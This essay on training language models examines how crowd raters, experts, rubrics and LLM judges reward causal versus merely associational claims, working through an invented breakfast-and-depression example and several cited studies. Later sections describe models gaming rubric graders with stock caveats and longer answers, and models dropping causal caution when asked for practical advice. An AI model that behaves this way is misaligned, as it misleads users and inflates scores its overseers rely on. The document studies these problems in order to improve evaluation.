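Some psychologists think their field's norm against causal language does more harm than good. Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020), in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, examine four published articles that avoid openly causal claims but make little sense unless read causally. One uses "predicts" in its title to link childhood self-control to health and wealth, but later calls self-control "a clear target for intervention policy", which it would be only if self-control affects those outcomes.

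Grosz and colleagues argue that researchers who don't admit to asking a causal question also don't state their assumptions about confounders. They may then fail to adjust for an important confounder, or adjust for something that distorts the result. They are also hard to criticize, because they can always reply that they only reported an association. For example, someone could recommend breakfast for low mood based on a survey and, when challenged, say that the survey was never presented as evidence of a cause. Later authors may then cite the finding as causal.

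The proposed remedy is to state the causal question openly, set out the assumptions needed to answer it, and check how much the result would change if those assumptions were wrong. The four articles are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues find this argument compelling, but they also explain what the norm is for. Words such as "predicts" let researchers report a pattern accurately without committing to an explanation. Such wording could also keep readers from thinking that a study has proved a cause, and make them wary of policy advice that depends on one. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues warn that dropping the norm without better training and stricter methods could lead to stronger claims without stronger evidence.

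Experiments give this defence of the norm mixed support. In the study by Isch and colleagues, associational wording made readers less likely to write causal summaries, so careful wording protects some readers. The psychologists' ratings provide no evidence that such wording also makes experts more wary of policy advice.

The norm is probably better justified in chatbot answers than in journal articles. A researcher who makes an openly causal claim can spend pages defending its assumptions, while a chatbot that writes "lowers depression" usually gives the reader nothing to check. But the advice Grosz and colleagues give journal reviewers would also suit expert raters: ask what question a study was meant to answer and what assumptions it relied on, instead of just objecting to causal wording.

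Experts who check only for causal wording could mark down causal claims that the evidence supports. Grosz and colleagues say that editors and reviewers ask authors to remove causal wording, and *Avoidance of causality outside experiments*, a study of 106 psychology researchers, also treats avoiding causal answers as the norm. Few experts would object to "smoking causes lung cancer", but the risk is greater for less familiar findings from strong observational designs, such as comparisons of identical twins raised together. Economists have embraced causal inference from observational data more than psychologists have, so an economist might accept an answer that a psychologist would mark down.

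No experiment appears to have tested whether expert raters are biased against justified causal claims. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues used only weak study designs and don't claim that their results would hold for stronger ones. But even a mild bias against justified causal claims could grow in training, just as a bias towards unjustified ones could. If experts chose a well-supported causal answer only 47 times in 100, training at a β of 0.1 would cut its share of the model's answers from 50% to about 23%.

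### Experts and crowds on the same answers

The best comparison of expert and crowd choices uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers to general questions. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with graduate degrees in a relevant field and two crowd workers judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other.

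Experts and crowd workers gave the same verdict on 76.4% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the whole dataset), and on the remaining 14.4% one group declared a tie while the other picked a winner. The comparison covers only pairs on which each group was united, and these are probably easier to judge than the rest.

The two experts also gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset, so one expert's choice does little to predict another's. Hiring experts would help only if their choices differed consistently from crowd raters' over many pairs.

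The comparison can't show whether experts treat causal claims differently. MultiPref's raters also judged which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, but they did not score causal claims separately. A disagreement between the groups also doesn't show which one was right. The dataset could still be used to test whether experts chose the associational answer more often than crowd workers did. If the two answers claimed different relations in 5% of pairs, the test would have about 520 pairs. Someone would also have to judge the evidence behind each claim.

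*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a very small study, also had ten laypeople and five physicians rate the same chatbot answers to questions like those patients ask. The laypeople rated every chatbot favourably and barely distinguished between them. They had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete, but they put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. The physicians scored accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm, but did not score causal claims separately.

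*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that had no lay raters but shows how experts' choices relate to their own detailed judgments. It analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians. In 5,168 of these comparisons, the clinicians had also scored both answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. The table shows how the chosen answer's score compared with the other's. Its first two columns are calculated from the published rates.

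| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, when a clinician gave two answers different scores for managing uncertainty, the clinician chose the better-scored answer about 93% of the time (54.7 / 58.7). The clinicians therefore rarely chose against their own judgment, although some may have adjusted their scores to match their choice. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, partly because so many chosen answers scored no higher than the rejected ones, but most of those pairs were tied, which is common on a five-point scale.

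The ties could still matter for causal wording. When clinicians see no difference in accuracy or uncertainty, they have to choose on other grounds. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A clinician who doesn't consider "lowers" less accurate than "is associated with lower" may therefore choose between the two answers for the same reasons as a crowd rater. None of the criteria in the analysis deals specifically with causal claims.

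Jha gives no costs for either group, but experts usually cost more. The extra money can reduce a bias that more crowd labels can't remove. Suppose, with invented prices, that a developer can afford either 10,000 crowd choices or 1,000 expert ones about claims with weak evidence. If the crowd prefers the causal answer 53% of the time, the larger sample will only measure that bias more precisely. If experts prefer it 40% of the time, the smaller sample will be noisier but will still correctly favor the non-causal answer. Developers could limit the expense by sending only questions about causes to experts.

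Replacing crowd workers with LLM judges might not have the same benefit. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the judges had learned from crowd workers' preferences, but Jha did not test that explanation.

### Guidance, sources and search tools

Giving ordinary raters better information may be cheaper than hiring experts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps. Starting from an existing reward model, they had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference data, with a different amount of support for each set. They then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on standard benchmarks.

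| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without the new data | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, including search engines and LLM assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The scores of reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators checked the data. The gain of 0.4 could therefore reflect differences in the data, and the step from 0.4 to 1.1 is barely larger than that margin. The improvement from the full protocol is much clearer, though practice may have contributed if the annotators used it last.

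The protocol required annotators to fact-check with a web search and allowed them to consult language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so the result can't show whether searching, LLM assistance or the stricter rules made the difference.

The benchmarks measure general reward-model quality in areas such as conversation, mathematics, coding and safety. A reward model could improve on all of these and still score "lowers depression" above "is associated with lower depression".

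Search tools may help raters less with causal claims than with plain facts. A rater can usually look up the capital of a country, but a search on breakfast and depression may turn up news stories and research papers that also overstate the evidence for a causal link. An LLM assistant could make the same mistake, since GPT-4.1 wrote causal summaries of most abstracts that reported only associations. To catch the overstatement, the rater has to find out what kind of study the claim is based on, which takes time that crowd workers may not be paid for.

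An expert could do that work once for each question and write a short note for all its raters, such as "The only evidence is a survey taken at a single point in time." Crowd raters would still need to know what such a survey can't show. A short lesson might teach them this, as the algebra exercise seemed to do for Seifert and colleagues' students.

Guidance that describes the survey without stating its limits might make "lowers depression" seem better supported than it is. Scatterplots had this effect on doubtful claims in Law and colleagues' experiment.

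Developers could test a note or lesson by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the raters in the breakfast experiment. Suppose that, among raters who didn't get it, the causal answer won 55% of the time when the evidence came from a survey and 70% when it came from a trial. Good guidance might lower the survey figure to 45% and leave the trial figure at 70%. If the trial figure also fell, to 60%, raters would have learned from the guidance to distrust causal verbs whatever the evidence.

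## Grading causal claims with rubrics

Even a well-informed rater who compares two answers has to combine accuracy, clarity and length into one choice. A grader with a rubric instead marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer and adds up the points. A criterion about causal claims then counts for a fixed number of points, however clear or short the answer is.

### How criteria become a score

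HealthBench, a test of health answers that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example of rubric grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative ones, and divides the total by the sum of the positive points available. A result below 0 becomes 0. In one example, a user asked about a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure. The answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, lost 10 for not telling the user to call for emergency help, and missed two other criteria worth 10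 and 8. Its total of −3 out of 25 became a score of 0.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on scores of this kind. Their reward for an answer is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

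Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better overall, but clarity can again make up for an unsupported causal claim.

Neither version uses a reward model trained on raters' choices, so a crowd's preference for causal wording could affect the reward only through the criteria or the judge.

### What published criteria cover

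One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as hedging appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain. A sample criterion gives 5 points for suitable hedging in uncertain areas. "Eating breakfast may lower depression" could earn those points even though it is a causal claim, because the criterion covers how certain an answer is, not whether it claims causation or correlation.

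Published descriptions of HealthBench don't appear to report how many of its criteria concern causation or study design. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the benchmark for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. A physician could therefore write a criterion that rewards a causal claim based only on surveys, and the scoring would not flag it.

Some of the expert choices that Hou and colleagues audited came from *ResearchQA*. To build it, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to turn literature reviews from 75 fields into 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria. They sorted the criteria by keyword and checked how often the best system they tested, a research tool from Perplexity, did not fully meet criteria of each kind.

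| What the criterion asks for | Share of criteria | Not completely met |
|---|---|---|
| A cause or impact | 15.5% | 46.3% |
| A comparison | 14.2% | 51.9% |
| Examples | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A particular citation | 8.3% | 89.3% |
| Limitations | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| Something else | 48.1% | 43.6% |

At about 7.5 criteria per question, that is one limitation criterion for every five questions. Keyword sorting may have put some criteria about study design under "something else". Criteria about causes and impacts are nearly six times as common, but they check whether an answer mentions an effect, not whether the evidence supports it. One example checks whether the answer mentions that a type of knee surgery preserves a ligament. A similar criterion about the benefits of breakfast would reward an answer for saying that breakfast "lowers depression".

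*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes an item on whether causal reasoning is appropriate. Graders skip this item if an answer neither makes nor needs a causal claim. To get the top mark on a separate item about valid reasoning, an answer must weigh competing interpretations "without overstating what can be concluded". Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether graders agree when they use the rubric.

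### A rubric for the breakfast question

Here is a short rubric for the question of whether eating breakfast helps with depression, when the invented survey is the only evidence:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the evidence is a one-time survey | +3 |
| Names a plausible confounder, such as income | +2 |
| Gives a usable answer about whether breakfast helps | +5 |
| Claims an effect more firmly than the survey supports | −4 |

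Suppose the grader considers "lowers" and "may lower" usable, but not the two associational answers, because neither says whether breakfast helps. Only "lowers" gets the deduction. None of the four answers mentions the survey or a confounder, so it helps to add two longer ones:

- **Overstated with caveats:** "Eating breakfast lowers depression, according to a one-time survey, though income may also play a part."
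- **Complete:** "In a one-time survey, people who ate breakfast reported fewer depressive symptoms, but people with more money may both eat breakfast and feel better. Nobody knows yet whether breakfast itself helps, so try it if you like, but don't rely on it."

The first two columns of scores use HealthBench's rule, with a deduction of 4 or 8 points. The third uses Gunjal and colleagues' category weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion (here, the usable answer), 0.7 for an important one (the survey), 0.3 for an optional one (the confounder) and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall (the overstated claim).

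| Answer | 4-point deduction | 8-point deduction | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| May lower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Is associated with lower | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| May be associated with lower | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Overstated with caveats | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The complete answer scores highest in every column, but the overstated answer scores higher than the accurate associational one in the first and third. That order reverses only if the deduction exceeds the points for a usable answer. Even then, the two answers tie under HealthBench's rule, which raises negative scores to 0.

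Caveats also offset much of the penalty for overstatement. With a 4-point deduction, the overstated answer with caveats scores higher than the "may lower" answer, and it scores lower only with the larger deduction.

The wording of the criteria can matter more than the weights. If the grader accepted "is associated with lower" as usable, the answer with that wording would score 0.50 in the first two columns and 0.66 in the third, well above the answer that says "lowers" in each. The rubric could also give the points for a usable answer only if the answer stays within the evidence. With a 4-point deduction, the overstated answer with caveats would then drop from 0.60 to 0.10.

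Rubric weights may matter less across thousands of questions. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. But this average can hide individual questions where helpfulness and accuracy conflict, as they do in the breakfast example.

### Missing criteria

The complete breakfast answer would keep its perfect score even if it also recommended breakfast instead of treatment, because the rubric has no criterion for that advice. A preference rater could object to anything in the answer, including errors nobody expected.

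Developers could combine rubric scores with an LLM judge's direct choice of the better answer. In ResearchQA, the judge's choice alone agreed with experts 71% of the time, and adding rubric scores raised agreement to 74%. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The combination covers more than the rubric alone, but it also lets the judge's general preferences affect the grade, including any preference for causal wording.

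Better sources for rubric criteria could also fill some gaps. *GAPS* generates criteria from clinical guidelines using GRADE, a system for rating the strength of medical evidence. Many questions outside medicine, such as whether street lighting reduces the number of moths, have no comparable guidelines.

Rubric criteria drawn from other texts can repeat those texts' mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a language model worked better for training when the model was given a reference answer. But if the reference answer included the claim that breakfast lowers depression, the rubric would probably reward the same claim.

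### Stock caveats

A model can earn points for caution by adding the same few sentences to every answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that current models could do this easily. It tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six correlations about the use of AI in organisations, none of which was enough to establish a cause. The models kept their causal caution in 91.7% to 100% of answers when the prompt had an academic framing, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice.

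When asked in one sentence to reconsider their judgment in terms of causal relationships, the models became cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases. They could evidently give cautious answers, and a rubric that rewarded caution in practical answers might get them to do so without being asked. But they could also learn to add a standard paragraph about confounders and leave their advice unchanged. Isch and colleagues' experiment with human readers suggests that such a paragraph might not help much, since a note about study design did not significantly reduce causal summaries.

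Long answers have a similar advantage. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, the Perplexity tool's answers grew from an average of 267 words to 1,431, and its rubric score rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. GPT-4.1-mini also graded more leniently than experts, judging 26.0% of criteria completely covered, compared with their 12.3%. A passing mention of "other factors" might therefore earn full credit.

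Stricter criteria could limit this. The breakfast rubric could require the answer to explain how income might produce the pattern and deduct points if its advice ignored the caveat. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding short, concrete examples to criteria raised agreement between people and LLM judges by 3% to 4%. Having a language model expand or rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by 15% to 20%, so people should probably write the examples themselves.

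### Penalties for true causal claims

A rubric that deducted points for every causal verb would penalize the correct claim that smoking causes lung cancer. With separate criteria for each question, the rubric for a question about smoking could instead award points for saying plainly that it causes lung cancer and deduct points for calling the link only an association. *CausalGame* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated games, has a criterion of this kind. The agent must identify the game's true causal mechanism, which the researchers know, instead of stopping at a correlation.

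Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics written for each question worked better in training than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. They think the general list missed what particular questions required and the mistakes models commonly made on them.

The drawback is that someone has to assess the evidence behind each causal question and update the rubric when a new trial appears. Experts can get this wrong too, as the psychologists did when they marked down a study's design for its causal wording.

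Telling graders what the evidence is might at least help them agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In a subset with labels for uncertainty, the rate depended on the kind of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
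| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

If the same pattern holds for causal claims, physicians who know that a single survey is the only evidence should agree fairly easily on whether "lowers" overstates it. They would disagree more if they had to guess what research existed. The difference could be small, though, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

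### LLM judges and hedged answers

Most rubric scores come from LLM judges because people would take too long to grade thousands of answers against many criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. A judge with this level of average agreement could still be biased against careful wording.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a test for this bias. In the first part, five LLM judges used a question and a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer was correct. In the second, they chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing the facts. The table shows how often the judges marked GPT-4's correct answers as correct in the first part and picked the correct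 answer in the second.

| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, hedged | Pair, neither hedged | Pair, only correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Nine people did the first task on a smaller sample and judged plain answers correctly 87.3% of the time and hedged ones 87.0% of the time. This is consistent with signs that preference raters dislike hedges, because the nine people had a reference answer and judged only correctness, whereas preference raters usually have no reference and judge the whole answer.

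A judge with this bias could misrank the breakfast answers. If it rejected "may lower depression" as unusable because of the hedge, that answer's score would drop from 0.50 to 0, below the 0.10 for "lowers depression". The judge might not penalize "is associated with", but the researchers didn't test causal or associational wording.

Companies have since released much stronger judges, and the larger models in each family were generally less affected, though GPT-4o was affected far more than GPT-4-turbo when judging single answers. Changing the judges' instructions helped only partly.

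Specific criteria may help more, because they specify what the judge should look for. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of various sizes score practitioner-approved answers and altered versions of those answers. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often when given a rubric, and small judges improved the most. But the experiment didn't isolate hedges, so it can't show whether rubrics remove the bias against them.

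The wording of a criterion may also sway the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple model could predict LLM judges' verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. Some of that predictability could be legitimate, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Developers can check for bias by having the judge grade the same answer with and without a hedge. The hedge should not change the judge's verdict on whether the answer mentions the survey, for example.

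### Training on rubrics

Rubric training has clearly raised rubric scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
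| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in the main evaluations, so some of the gain may come from learning to match its grading preferences. In a separate experiment, rubric training also raised scores on difficult multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's overall mark. The judge's preferences can't explain that gain, but multiple-choice scores don't measure causal wording.

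Deducting points for overstatement might not change a model's behaviour either. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included pitfalls, which are criteria about mistakes to avoid, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, so pitfalls written by people might work better.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes later work that uses rubrics in training to penalise unsound mathematical steps even when the final answer is right. Drawing a causal conclusion from survey data is a similar error, but mathematical steps are much easier to check.

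No published study appears to have measured whether rubric training reduces causal overstatement. A higher rubric score alone wouldn't show a reduction. In the breakfast example, a model that learned to mention the survey and income would raise its score from 0.10 to 0.60 while still claiming that eating breakfast lowers depression.
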